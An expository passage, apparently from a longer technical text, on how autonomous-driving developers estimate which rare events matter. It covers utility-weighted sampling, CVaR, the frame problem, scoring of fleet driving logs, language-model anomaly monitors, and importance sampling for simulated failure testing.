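So far we have assumed that the agent knows its expected losses. In practice it has to estimate them, often by imagining a handful of possible outcomes. In *Over-representation of extreme events in decision-making reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu asked how a mind with time to simulate only a few outcomes should choose which ones.

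The obvious way to evaluate a choice is to simulate its outcomes in proportion to their probabilities and average their values. Suppose, for example, that surviving a round of Russian roulette with a six-round revolver brings a thrill worth 1 unit, and dying is worth minus one billion. A player using this method needs 51 simulated rounds to be 99.99% sure of declining. If the chance of disaster is one in a million instead of one in six, the player needs nearly 700,000 simulations to have even a 50% chance of imagining it at least once.

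Lieder and colleagues' alternative builds on importance sampling, a statistical method that draws some cases more often than they occur and then weights the results to correct for it. (The "importance" in the name is not the avoidable loss.) Let p(o) be the probability of outcome o, and Δu(o) the utility gained or lost in that outcome by taking the action instead of declining it. The estimate varies least from one set of samples to another if the chance of simulating o is

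q(o) ∝ p(o) · |Δu(o) − E[Δu]|

This formula contains the expected value that the agent is trying to find. Lieder and colleagues therefore replace it with a guess, such as the average from similar past decisions. With a guess of zero the rule becomes

q(o) ∝ p(o) · |Δu(o)|

Utility-weighted sampling changes how often outcomes are simulated, then corrects for this by giving each simulated outcome a weight of 1/|Δu(o)|. In Russian roulette, death comes up in more than 99.99% of these simulations, so one simulation is nearly always enough to include it. In the one-in-a-million example, a single simulation includes the disaster at least 99.85% of the time.

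The method's estimates are biased. The true expected value of a round of Russian roulette is about −167 million units, but an agent that draws one sample will almost always estimate −1 billion. The agent exaggerates the loss sixfold but still makes the right choice. The bias shrinks quickly as the number of samples grows. With only a few samples, erratic estimates do more harm than biased ones, so the method introduces some bias to make the estimates steadier.

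Utility-weighted sampling is less reliable when an action's expected gains and losses nearly balance. Suppose that an action gains 1 unit almost always and loses 900,000 units once in a million times. Its expected value is about +0.1, so the agent should take it. But the method draws the disaster 47% of the time, and an agent with one sample will then wrongly decline. The agent chooses correctly slightly more often than a coin toss would, but it estimates the action's value as either +1 or −900,000. A builder could use such estimates to choose between two actions, but their size is not a reliable measure of risk.

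For a choice between two actions, Lieder and colleagues replace Δu(o) with the difference in utility between them. Outcomes that are equally good or bad under both actions are therefore never simulated. An agent deciding whether to brake would never simulate the meteor, because it is equally bad whether or not the agent brakes, which is also why its avoidable loss is zero.

A mind that samples in this way may also misjudge how often extreme events happen. The researchers asked 100 people to estimate how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015, and excluded 22 who failed attention checks. Across 37 events, people tended to overestimate frequency more when the event seemed more extreme (rank correlation 0.46). They overestimated suicide by 927% and divorce by 27%. The result fits the theory, but news coverage could also explain part of it. An earlier study had linked overestimation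 to media attention.

By contrast, *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* reports that people who learned the odds from experience chose as though rare outcomes happened less often than they did. The effect was weaker when the rare outcome was also extreme, but rarity had much more influence than extremity. People may therefore over-represent extremes and still give rare disasters too little weight. Builders can keep a machine from confusing an event's frequency with its weight in decisions by storing true frequencies separately from the samples used for decisions.

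### Average loss and the worst few per cent

Two policies can have nearly the same average loss but very different worst cases. One way to account for this is to use conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance that gives the mean loss in the worst few per cent of outcomes.

Suppose a cautious policy loses 1 unit to delay on every trip, while a bold policy loses 900 units on one trip in 1,000 and nothing on the rest. The bold policy has the lower average loss, 0.9 units against 1. But over the worst 1% of trips (10 in 1,000), the cautious policy loses an average of 1 unit and the bold policy 90. Builders can use this average, called CVaR, instead of the expected loss in both terms of the avoidable-loss formula. If the agent usually follows the bold policy and its only alternative is the cautious one, this change raises the avoidable loss from 0 to 89 units.

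CVaR depends on how large a tail one chooses. The bold policy's CVaR is 18 for the worst 5% of trips and 900 for the worst 0.1%. The measure also ignores everything outside the chosen tail. A third policy that lost 50 units on every trip would have a CVaR of 50, better than the bold policy's 90, although its average loss would be more than 55 times as high. A developer who uses CVaR should therefore limit the average loss as well.

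Which events matter also depends on whether each outcome is a trip, a day or a year. One car's stop of a few minutes during the San Francisco power cut would hardly stand out among the worst trips, but that day might come near the top of a list of the fleet's worst days.

### Losses that the formula misses or exaggerates

The avoidable loss is accurate only if the losses used to compute it are accurate. If the reward contains no penalty for blocking an ambulance, the formula gives zero for a car that blocks one, no matter how often this happens. Collecting more data doesn't help, because someone has to set the penalty.

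Even when a harm has been assigned a numerical value, the ranking may depend on that value. In the table, the mattress ranks above the child for immediate action because hitting a child counts as 5 million units. Above about 24 million, the child would rank first. Builders can vary each uncertain value over a reasonable range and see whether the order changes. If it does, they should state that the ranking partly depends on the values they chose.

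Sometimes the loss can be measured but falls on people whom the reward leaves out. For example, a robotaxi might have to choose between waiting two minutes where it stands and spending five minutes pulling into a side street. Waiting also delays 40 drivers behind it by two minutes each. For the passenger alone, waiting is best, so its avoidable loss is zero. Counting everyone, waiting takes 82 person-minutes and pulling aside takes 5, so the avoidable loss is 77 person-minutes. The cars that blocked intersections on 4 July imposed losses of this kind on other drivers. Even an accurate importance estimator would learn to ignore such events if it were trained only on passengers' losses.

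Tiny probabilities of enormous losses cause the opposite problem, because they can dominate the sum. In Nautilus, Levesque considers a new technology meant to combat a problem that kills 36,000 people a year. In his example, the average number of deaths across simulations of the technology keeps jumping. Before the last jump, the average is 10,000, so adopting the technology looks right. A single run with 100 trillion deaths then raises the average to 100,000, and adopting it looks wrong. He admits that nothing could kill that many people, but the arithmetic would work the same way with smaller numbers. A one-in-a-million chance of 10 billion deaths adds 10,000 to the average, and a one-in-a-billion chance of 100 trillion adds 100,000. The decision therefore depends on the least likely outcome, for which the simulations provide the least evidence.

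The same thing could happen with the plastic bag. Suppose the agent assigns a one-in-a-billion chance that the bag holds something that would cause a loss of 10 trillion units, which stopping would prevent. The avoidable loss is then 10,000 units, more than five times that of the mattress. By the 3/n rule, it would take about 3 billion bags, all harmless, to show with 95% confidence that the chance is below one in a billion.

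The formula compares actions, which solves part of the problem. A disaster that is equally likely whether the car stops or drives on cancels out, so builders can ask for some evidence that stopping would help before they count the disaster. They could also cap the size of any loss, but then all disasters above the cap would count the same. Or they could ignore probabilities below some minimum. A minimum of one in a million per trip would exclude events that Waymo's fleet meets regularly, so the minimum would have to apply to the whole fleet over its working life.

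### The frame problem

Even if the probability and value of every outcome were settled, an agent would still have to find the relevant facts in time to act on them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrates this difficulty in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) with three imaginary robots. Each has to rescue its spare battery from a room where the battery is on a wagon with a time bomb.

The first robot pulls the wagon out of the room. It knows that the bomb is on the wagon but fails to realise that the bomb will come too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the side effects of its actions before acting. The bomb goes off just after this robot has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. The third robot can label implications as relevant or irrelevant, but its bomb explodes while it sits outside the room listing the irrelevant ones to ignore.

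John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes coined the term "frame problem" for a difficulty with programs that reason by formal logic. Such a program needs rules stating what an action leaves unchanged, for example that moving a blue block leaves it blue. With 100 types of action and 1,000 properties, it could need up to 100,000 such rules. Dennett uses the term for the broader problem of how any agent applies the right knowledge in time.

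An agent that knows the exact probability of every event still has to work out which events matter. Dennett supposes that the second robot knows the exact probability of every effect it could detect, including 0.7864 that the wheels will make a noise and 0.997 that the bomb will stay on the wagon. The robot still has to pick out the second probability from all the others. Dennett concludes that an agent must ignore most of what it knows, without first examining each item to decide whether to ignore it.

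Computing the exact avoidable loss presents the same difficulty. Suppose it takes a tenth of a second per object and a street scene contains 200 objects. Scoring them all would take 20 seconds, in which a car at 30 mph travels nearly 270 metres. Two objects can also be dangerous together, such as a van and a child, and scoring all 19,900 pairs would take 33 minutes. A hundred processors in parallel would cut this to 20 seconds, but they would still need about 22 minutes to score the 1.3 million groups of three.

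The agent could try to compute only the scores that are worth the time. *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* treats a person's thinking as a series of choices between gathering more information and acting on what they have. But if each choice needs a long calculation, the agent ends up like the third robot. At some point it has to use a quick rule to choose what to consider further. An estimator that took a millisecond per object could score all 200 in a fifth of a second and pass the top five to the exact calculation. If it ranked the mattress sixth, though, the agent would never calculate the mattress's exact score.

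Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, argued that the frame problem arises partly from the mistaken assumption that internal representations guide intelligent behaviour (discussed in Wheeler, 2008, *Cognition in Context*). If Dreyfus is right, an agent that responds to its surroundings without consulting a store of facts may spend much less effort sorting relevant facts from irrelevant ones.

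Some learned policies, such as neural networks that turn camera images into steering commands, can produce an answer in a fixed time without going through a list of facts, so they might seem to work this way. But they learn what is relevant from training, which contains few rare situations. Dennett raised a similar doubt about programs that relied on stereotyped scenes, such as a typical visit to a restaurant. They performed well as long as the world matched their stereotypes but could not recover gracefully when it didn't.

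The frame problem therefore shows only that an agent short of time cannot compute the exact score for everything. A learned system may still be able to recognise what matters, for example by estimating the score. In *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior*, Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar (2024) trained a network to navigate a simulated space, with the option of pausing to imagine possible routes. The network learned to plan when planning was worth the time. Mattar and Daw's exact calculation requires working out the effect of every possible update in advance. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* replaces it with a rule that needs less computation, choosing memories by how often the agent has had an experience and how the environment is laid out. This rule comes close to the exact method in several navigation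 tasks.

Both results come from small simulated worlds, where researchers can compare a shortcut with a full calculation. They can't make that comparison on a city street, where a fast network may fail as the first robot did when it acted promptly and overlooked the bomb. The car's builders have more time than the car does, and can spend hours reviewing a drive to estimate what a different action would have saved.

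## Scoring recorded experience to find the events that matter

Builders can't work out the avoidable loss for every moment of a fleet's driving. In one search for unusual events, Waymo went through 6.4 million miles of driving logs. Reviewing them by hand at ten minutes per mile would take more than a million hours. Builders therefore give each recording a score that is quick to compute and spend their time on the recordings that score highest. The usual scores measure something other than avoidable loss, so each misses some events that matter and picks out some that don't.

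### Rules about danger

An engineer can write rules that describe danger and have a program search for it. *Mining the Long Tail* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) combines five such rules. Each rule gives every tenth of a second a score between 0 and 1, and the total score is their weighted sum.

| Rule | How the score is computed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt driving | Jerk divided by 8 m/s³, or yaw acceleration divided by 3 rad/s², whichever is larger | 0.40 |
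| Approaching road users | Distance times closing speed, divided by 200, for the road user with the highest value | 0.05 |
| Road edge | 1 minus the distance to the edge divided by 2 m | 0.05 |
| Lane deviation | Distance from the nearest lane centre divided by 1.5 m | 0.47 |
| Crowding | Number of road users divided by 20 | 0.03 |

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and yaw acceleration is the rate at which the speed of turning changes.

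The second rule gives the top score to a vehicle 10 metres away that approaches head-on at 20 metres per second and would hit the car in half a second. It gives the same score to a vehicle 100 metres away that approaches at 2 metres per second and would take 50 seconds to reach the car. Dividing distance by closing speed, instead of multiplying them, gives the time to collision, which distinguishes the two cases. *SAIL* uses a measure of this kind for collision risk.

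Abrupt driving and lane deviation account for 87% of the weight, and both describe how the recorded driver drove, not what threatened the car. A routine lane change on an empty road scores at least 0.47 as the car crosses the line. A driver heading steadily towards a collision in the middle of the lane may score little more than 0.05.

Rules also find only the dangers that somebody thought of. None of these five would respond to a child hidden behind a parked van. An engineer could add a rule for parked vans near schools, but would probably do so only after an accident or a near miss.

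### Rare objects and hard objects

Instead of describing danger, builders can look for whatever is unlike the rest of their data. Jiang and colleagues, who worked at Waymo, did this for vehicles. Their detector finds objects in lidar data, which record distances measured with laser pulses, and describes each object with a list of numbers called features. A second network, a normalizing flow, then estimates how common that combination of features is. It learns a reversible map from the features x to a point z in a simple bell-shaped distribution, whose probabilities are easy to compute:

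log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(dz/dx)|

The last term corrects for how much the map stretches or squeezes the space around x. The rareness score is −log p(x), so objects in thinly populated regions score highest.

Earlier researchers had applied such flows directly to pixels and found that unfamiliar images sometimes received higher probabilities than familiar ones. Applying them to the detector's features instead largely avoids this. The objects that scored as rarest in Waymo's data included flatbed trailers, truck loading ramps and a motorcycle underneath a trailer, but also some wrongly labelled boxes. The rarer the objects were, the smaller the share the detector found. But a low density doesn't show that an object matters. An odd trailer parked behind a fence gets the same rareness score as the same trailer across the lane if the detector produces the same features for both.

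Another way to find gaps in training is to train several models and see where they disagree. Jiang and colleagues trained five detectors that differed only in their random starting values and computed the variance of the five detection scores for each object. The detectors disagreed about rare objects, but also about objects that would stay hard to detect even with more training examples, such as a car almost entirely hidden behind a bus.

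The team therefore discarded objects more than 50 metres away or with fewer than 200 lidar points. To test the effect, they used each method to choose 1,268 object tracks (recordings of one object over time) for people to label. Vehicles longer than 7 metres, which make up less than 4% of all vehicles, served as known examples of rare objects.

| How the tracks were chosen | Share of large vehicles among them |
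|---|---|
| At random | 2.6% |
| Disagreement among five detectors | 13.7% |
| Disagreement, without hard objects | 24.6% |
| Low density | 30.6% |
| Low density, without hard objects | 31.9% |

Two simple cut-offs nearly doubled the share of large vehicles that disagreement alone had found. Retraining confirmed the value of separating rare objects from hard ones. Using the correct answers to choose the objects on which the detector did worst favoured hard objects and did not help. With rare objects added, a detector trained on human labels for about 16% of the data and automatic labels for the rest matched one trained on human labels for all of it.

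These results concern a detector's accuracy. The same filter could make a car drive worse, because it would throw out examples such as a child almost hidden behind a van. More of these examples may never help a detector see the child, but they can teach the car to slow down. Builders should filter out hard objects when they want to improve detection, and keep them when they are looking for situations that call for a different action.

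Guillen-Perez applies disagreement to actions instead of objects. Five "scout" models learn to imitate recorded drivers, each from a different 80% of the training data. For any moment in the recordings, the score is

variance of the five accelerations + variance of the five yaw rates

If four scouts would hold their speed and the fifth would brake at 5 m/s², the first variance is 4. The two variances have different units, so builders should put them on a common scale before adding them. Otherwise acceleration, which ranges from −10 to 8 in this system, will far outweigh the yaw rate, which ranges from −1 to 1.

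Scouts can disagree strongly when little is at stake. If they split between following a slow tractor and overtaking it, the situation will get a high score even if both choices are safe. A dangerous situation can also get a low score, because any two scouts share three quarters of their training data. If those data contain no flooded roads, all five may choose to drive into the water.

### Surprise and the trouble with noise

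Surprise is the gap between what a model predicted and what then happened, such as the distance between a cyclist's predicted position in three seconds and their actual position. Recordings include the outcome, so developers can compute surprise without human labels. Prioritised replay, a training method, uses a related error to choose which past experiences an agent learns from again.

The score depends on the model as much as on the event. *SAIL* points out that a scenario that is trivial for one model may be challenging for another. Improving the prediction model will therefore produce a different list of important events from the same recordings.

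Surprise also comes late. In the Santa Monica accident, a model that predicted pedestrians' movements would have made its largest error when the child ran out, too late for braking to prevent the collision. Reviewers who search for surprises need to look at the seconds before each one, and they will miss the many similar occasions when a child stayed on the kerb, because nothing surprising happened.

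A worse problem is that pure noise stays surprising for ever. The average squared error of a prediction has two parts:

average squared error = noise + (prediction − true average)²

Training can shrink the second part but not the first. Suppose gusts of wind move a plastic bag randomly, with a standard deviation of half a metre over the next second. Even a perfect model of the wind's average effect will have a mean squared error of 0.25 m². For a new kind of delivery robot, the error may start at 1 m², but after a thousand examples it might be 0.01 m². The bag is then 25 times as surprising as the robot. Researchers on curiosity call this the noisy-TV problem, because an agent that seeks surprise may keep watching a screen of static indefinitely.

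One remedy is to score each event by how much its error falls with further training. The robot then scores high at first, while the bag scores very low. Ensemble disagreement can also help, because models that have all learned the true average will agree on it, however noisy the outcomes are. But this works only partly, since Jiang and colleagues' five detectors still disagreed about distant and half-hidden objects.

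Noise can also matter. A drunk man stumbling along the kerb may be as unpredictable as the bag. No amount of training will let the car predict where he will step next, but it should still give him more room. Selecting events only by what the model can still learn would discard the encounter with him as well as the one with the bag.

### What the driver did

Guillen-Perez's third signal is based on the idea that when a skilled driver brakes hard, something probably called for it. It sorts millions of recorded moments into a grid by acceleration and yaw rate, and gives each moment a higher score the fewer others share its cell. If 40% of moments fall in the cell for driving straight ahead and one in 100,000 falls in the cell for emergency braking, weighting by the plain inverse of frequency would give a braking moment 40,000 times as much weight as a straight-ahead one. The method smooths the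 frequencies to make such ratios less extreme.

This signal is a closer measure of avoidable loss than rarity of appearance is, because it shows that the driver chose not to carry on as usual. It correctly gives a low score to a drifting bag that the driver ignores, but it would give a high score if the driver braked needlessly for the bag.

The signal fails when the driver overlooks the hazard or responds too weakly. When a fleet scores its own recordings, the "expert" driver is the system that needs correcting. The Waymo car in San Antonio approached the flood water at reduced speed. Slowing down gently is a common action, so the score would have been low even though the car should have stopped.

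### A comparison of six scores

Guillen-Perez compared driving agents trained on data selected with three of these signals: hand-written rules, disagreement among the five scouts, and rarity of the driver's action. He used each signal at two levels, giving six scores. At the timestep level, training drew individual moments, with high-scoring moments drawn more often. At the scenario level, it drew whole recordings. For disagreement and action rarity, a recording's score was taken from near the highest score among its moments.

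All the agents learned by offline reinforcement learning, which uses recorded driving without letting the agent try actions on the road. They trained on over 100,000 scenarios from Waymo's open motion dataset, then drove in a simulator on 1,000 other scenarios from it.

| How training data were drawn | Collisions | Left the road | Ran a red light | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly | 16.0% | 29.5% | 15.0% | 63.5% |
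| Uniformly, with added imitation | 14.0% | 24.0% | 13.5% | 64.5% |
| Hand rules, timestep | 8.0% | 20.5% | 3.5% | 74.5% |
| Hand rules, scenario | 11.5% | 25.5% | 5.0% | 72.0% |
| Disagreement, timestep | 5.5% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 81.0% |
| Disagreement, scenario | 8.5% | 22.0% | 3.0% | 75.0% |
| Action rarity, timestep | 6.5% | 16.5% | 4.0% | 79.5% |
| Action rarity, scenario | 9.0% | 17.0% | 5.0% | 78.5% |

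All six scores reduced collisions, and disagreement at the timestep level cut them by almost two thirds. For each signal, scoring at the timestep level prevented more collisions than scoring at the scenario level, though the scenario level did better on some measures of planning. With hand rules at the scenario level, the agent made the most progress along its route, but it left the road slightly more often than the agent with uniform sampling and added imitation.

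The results don't establish which signal is best. With 1,000 test scenarios, 5.5% and 6.5% correspond to 55 and 65 collisions, a difference that chance could easily produce, and the results table has no error bars. All 32 percentages above are multiples of 0.5, although 1,000 scenarios allow steps of 0.1. They may simply be rounded, but if they came from only 200 scenarios, the counts would be 11 collisions for disagreement and 16 for hand rules. Even then, the drop from 16.0% to 5.5% would be too large to attribute to chance in the choice of scenarios.

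The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. Guillen-Perez describes imitation as part of all the agents' training, which would make 14.0% the fairer comparison. However, the descriptions of the training don't fully agree, since the main text gives 1 million steps and the appendix gives 510,000.

The study also doesn't check whether the moments with high scores were the ones that mattered. Three different signals all helped, perhaps largely because each gave the agent less empty road and more braking and turning. A control that sampled straight driving less often would show how much of the gain came from this. Without that control, the study supports replacing uniform sampling more strongly than it supports any definition of importance.

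It is also a single author's preprint, with tests only in simulation. The agent received the positions of nearby road users directly, so the tests didn't cover perception problems such as detecting a pedestrian in the dark. The test scenarios came from the same dataset as the training scenarios, so the results don't show that the scores would work on new kinds of event. Replication should take little work or compute, since the code is public and each agent took about 18 hours to train on one graphics card.

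### Searching with general models

Rules and small ensembles can't easily recognise a police officer waving traffic through a red light. General models that handle both images and text have a better chance, and developers now use them to search driving logs.

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo built a dataset of 4,021 unusual driving segments, each 20 seconds long. Waymo sorted its logs into 11 categories. Nine cover construction, intersections, pedestrians, cyclists, vehicles cutting in, debris, special vehicles, manoeuvres on single-lane roads, and manoeuvres on multi-lane roads. The tenth contains challenging scenes that people picked out by hand, using Gemini, Google's multimodal model, to search for certain unusual objects. The eleventh holds everything else.

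Most categories have written criteria, such as a cyclist losing control nearby, a uniformed person directing traffic, or a flooded road. A program can apply these criteria because Waymo's systems have already labelled objects, lanes and predicted movements in the logs.

In a case study of 6,391,012 miles, the automatic search selected 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept 30% of those, about 2,070 miles or 0.03% of the total. The search therefore reduced the reviewers' work nearly a thousandfold, even though most of its selections were wrong.

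The 30% figure is the share of selected miles that deserved selection. It doesn't measure how many such miles the search missed, which people can estimate only by reviewing miles it rejected. If they reviewed 1,000 rejected miles, chosen at random, and found nothing, the 3/n rule implies that up to 0.3% of the rejected miles could still contain long-tail events. That is about 19,000 miles, nine times as many as the search found. They would need to review about 9,300 rejected miles without finding any such events to show that the search had probably missed less than it found. The 0.03% is therefore the share this search found, and the true share could be higher.

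Xu and colleagues also collected human judgements that approximate avoidable loss. For each event, people chose three possible paths for the car and rated them from 0 to 10. They took off 2 points for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 point for needless braking or inefficiency. If one of the paths amounts to carrying on as usual, the difference between its rating and the best rating is a rough measure of how much the event matters. But the scale compresses large losses, because a collision and a minor traffic violation both start with a 2-point deduction and any further difference depends on the rater's discretion.

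*nuReasoning* relies more on a general model. It cut pre-filtered logs from the driverless-car company Motional into more than 100,000 clips of 30 seconds. Gemini 3.1 Pro described each scene, summarised what the car did, listed anything unusual, and then scored the clip from 1 to 10. To score 5 or more, a clip had to show the car changing its driving in response to the scene, for example by braking or yielding. The model received one front-camera image per second, so it could miss a vehicle approaching from behind or anything that lasted less than a second.

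Human experts reviewed the clips that scored 5 or more and confirmed 81.72% of them as long-tail cases. This figure isn't comparable with the 30% in Xu and colleagues' case study, because Motional's logs had already been through one filter, which raises the base rate, and the two teams used different definitions. The experts never saw clips that scored below 5, so the rate of misses is unknown here too. They were also checking labels that the model had already assigned, which may have made them more likely to agree.

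Most of the final clips are fairly mild. Scores of 5 and 6 make up 81.3% of the dataset. Scores of 9 and 10 make up only 0.4%, or about 80 of the 20,000 clips, which leaves little data for studying imminent collisions.

The same dataset contains a more direct signal. For several moments in most clips, Gemini also labelled other actions the car could have taken as safe, suboptimal or unsafe. If carrying on is unsafe and braking is safe, the moment has a high avoidable loss by definition, whatever the driver did. Experts agreed with 76.11% of these labels before correcting them, compared with 84.69% of the model's explanations of what the car actually did. Actions that nobody took seem to be harder for the model to judge, and the recording cannot show whether the model or the experts are right about them.

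### Waymo's Critic

Waymo also reviews its cars' driving automatically, using an AI system it calls the Critic. According to Waymo, the Critic checks for undesirable behaviour on the road and in simulation, including unsafe driving, traffic violations, rough turns and uncomfortable braking. It examines the millions of miles the fleet drives each week, and human engineers handle the most complex cases.

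The Critic has an advantage over scores that rely on the driver's response because it evaluates the driving instead of assuming it was right. It could in principle flag a car that slowed down for flood water when it should have stopped. The company's description gives no error rates, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how often the Critic catches such mistakes.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the company's driving system, simulator and Critic all use the same foundation model, a large general-purpose network that developers adapt to several tasks. Waymo says that without a good Critic, the driving system would risk "grading its own homework", but because the two share a model, they could still make the same mistakes. If that model represents deep and shallow water in the same way, the car may drive into a flood and the Critic may not flag the error.

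Suppose, for example, that the cars make a serious mistake in 100 out of 100,000 clips. A Critic that misses 5% of mistakes, regardless of their cause, would overlook about 5. But if half of the mistakes come from a weakness that the Critic shares with the cars, it could overlook more than 50. Its accuracy on ordinary mistakes would not reveal this. Waymo could measure how much their weaknesses overlap by having people review a random sample of the clips that the Critic passed, including clips in which the car barely reacted.

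### Judging whether an anomaly matters

Some unusual events consist entirely of familiar parts. A truck carrying traffic lights once confused a Tesla, which detected a stream of lights on the road ahead. The objects were traffic lights, but they were cargo and weren't controlling traffic. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) calls such cases semantic anomalies and tests whether a language model can recognise them.

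The researchers built driving scenes in a simulator, some with stop signs on billboards, traffic lights on trucks, or strange objects such as an elephant or a boat in the next lane. Twice a second, an object detector turned the camera image into a list of objects and their surroundings. An early OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, then assessed whether anything on the list could cause an error. For comparison, the researchers ran two standard anomaly detectors on the same scenes. One was SCOD, which measures how uncertain an object detector is, and the other used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of ordinary scenes.

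| Monitor | Semantic anomalies caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 92% | 22% |
| SCOD | 30% | 7% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 48% | 21% |

The first column makes all three look better than they are, because the researchers counted an anomaly as caught if the monitor raised an alarm at any point while it was in view, but counted false alarms at every check. A monitor that raised alarms at random on 22% of checks would catch about 92% of anomalies that stayed in view for five seconds. The language model seems to have done better than random alarms, because the Mahalanobis detector had almost the same false-alarm rate but caught only about half as many anomalies. The evidence was stronger when the researchers replaced the object detector's output with correct lists. The language model then caught every anomaly, and its false-alarm rate fell to 8%.

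The language model was poor, however, at catching the object detector's mistakes. It raised an alarm for only 9% of them, while SCOD did so for 80%, with similar rates of false alarms. A model that receives a written list has little chance of detecting errors in it. Developers who use language models to search recordings therefore still need another signal for errors in perception.

A second experiment showed that sensible judgements about a scene can be poor predictors of failure. A simulated robot arm had to put coloured blocks into bowls. Some trials included a distracting object that resembled a block or a bowl, such as a spatula with a square purple head. The language model flagged 86% of these objects and 16% of harmless ones, broadly as a person would. But the arm failed about 30% of the time even with no extra object on the table, often by reaching for empty space. The language model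 could not predict these failures because it had information about the scene but not about the policy's weaknesses.

Spotting an elephant in the next lane shows only that a model recognises unusual things. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) tests a two-stage system that also judges whether an anomaly calls for a response. A fast detector compares a description of the scene with stored descriptions of ordinary operation and flags the scene if it differs too much from them. A slower language model then decides whether the robot should carry on or switch to a fallback, such as landing somewhere else.

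The researchers tested the second stage on written scenes for an air taxi. The air taxi needed a fallback when a fighter jet was nearby, but not when a plane was on a known flight path, even if it had never encountered such a plane before.

| Language model | Dangerous anomalies flagged | Harmless anomalies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B) | 52% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, reasoning step by step | 82% | 28% |
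| GPT-4, answering at once | 65% | 6% |
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 89% | 10% |

Unlike most tests of anomaly detectors, this one counted unusual but harmless events as negatives. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 anomalies in a fleet's records call for a response. With GPT-4's rates, the second stage would flag about 45 of those 50, along with about 95 of the 950 harmless ones. Roughly a third of the flagged anomalies would call for a response, compared with 5% if reviewers looked at every anomaly.

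The rates could be worse on real recordings, because the model in this study received accurate text and did not have to interpret images. They could also be better, because far more capable models have appeared since. GPT-4 took about 19 seconds per answer, which is a serious delay for an aircraft but hardly matters for recordings. One copy of the model would take about 22 days to score 100,000 clips, and a hundred copies would take a few hours.

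### Matching signals to uses

*SAIL* found that the top 5% of trajectories by prediction error, by collision risk and by complexity of movement correspond to different kinds of scene. Averaging several signals can therefore give a low rank to an event that only one of them detects. A clip with scores of 1, 0 and 0 averages 0.33 and ranks below one that scores 0.4 on all three. Taking the highest-scoring clips from each signal separately avoids this. The choice of signals depends on what the builders want to find.

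| To find | Start with | Then check |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers that engineers already know | Hand-written rules | A random sample of rejected clips |
| Objects that the detector has seldom seen | Low density | Whether the labels are correct |
| Moments from which an agent may learn to drive better | Ensemble disagreement | Whether the rival actions lead to different losses |
| Gaps in a prediction model | Surprise | Whether the error falls with training |
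| Emergencies that a good driver handled | Rarity of the driver's action | Whether the action was needed |
| Familiar objects in misleading combinations | A language or vision-language model | Whether it received a correct description |
| Hazards that the driver overlooked | A model that judges the driving and its alternatives | Human review of clips in which the car barely reacted |

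## Searching simulations for failures the records do not contain

A fleet's recordings can't show a failure that no car has had yet. In a simulator, developers can put the car into situations that nobody has recorded and let it crash without hurting anyone. They want to find failures to fix, and to estimate how often each would happen on the road. Both are hard because a good driving system rarely fails in simulation either.

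### The cost of random testing

The simplest method is to draw situations at random, with the same frequencies as in ordinary traffic, and count the failures. If the probability of failure is p, then n runs produce n · p failures on average, and the count typically varies by about √(n · p). Dividing the second number by the first gives the relative standard error, the typical error as a share of the estimate:

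relative standard error ≈ 1 / √(n · p)

Estimating the failure rate with an error of 10% therefore takes about 100 failures. If the car fails once in a million runs, the team needs about 100 million runs to see that many. At ten seconds of computing per run, this would take one machine 32 years or a thousand machines 12 days, and the team would have to start again after every change to the software. By the 3/n rule, 3 million runs without a failure would show that the rate is probably below one in a million, but the engineers would have no example of a failure to study and fix.

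### Making failures common and correcting for it

Importance sampling, which Lieder and colleagues applied to imagined outcomes, is also the standard way to cut this cost. Let P(x) be the probability of situation x in ordinary traffic and Q(x) its probability in an altered simulator. Let c(x) be 1 if the car fails in x and 0 if it doesn't. Then

p = Σ P(x) · c(x) = Σ Q(x) · [P(x) / Q(x)] · c(x)

The second sum is an average over runs of the altered simulator in which each failure counts as P(x)/Q(x) failures instead of one. This ratio is the failure's weight. The ideal altered simulator would use

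Q*(x) = P(x) · c(x) / p

Every run would then fail with a weight of exactly p, so a single run would give p. Nobody can build this simulator without already knowing p and every situation in which the car fails, but the formula shows that the goal is to sample only failures, in proportion to how often they occur.

A cruder alteration also greatly reduces the number of runs needed. Suppose the car crashes only when a truck ahead sheds its load, which happens in one run in 100,000, and that it crashes in a tenth of those cases. Its failure probability is then one in a million. If the tester makes a truck shed its load in every run, one run in ten fails, and each failure has a weight of 1/100,000. The relative standard error is √(0.9 / (0.1 · n)), or 3/√n, which falls to 10% after 900 runs instead of 100 million.

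The same example shows how the method goes wrong. Suppose that in another 4 out of a million ordinary runs, the car hits a pedestrian who steps out from behind a bus. Its true failure probability is then 5 in a million. If the altered simulator never produces such a pedestrian, the tester will still report 1 in a million, give or take 10%. The error bar reflects only the variation among failures that appeared, so it doesn't account for a kind of failure that never appeared.

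An altered simulator that produces the pedestrian failure very occasionally, say in one run in 100,000, is hardly better than one that never produces it. The failure then has a weight of 0.4. More than 99% of tests with 900 runs will miss it and give estimates near 1 in a million. In the remaining tests, one such failure raises the estimate to about 445 in a million, 89 times the true value. The average over all tests is correct, but a tester who runs only one test will almost certainly underestimate the risk and see no sign of the error in the results.

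### Learning where an agent fails

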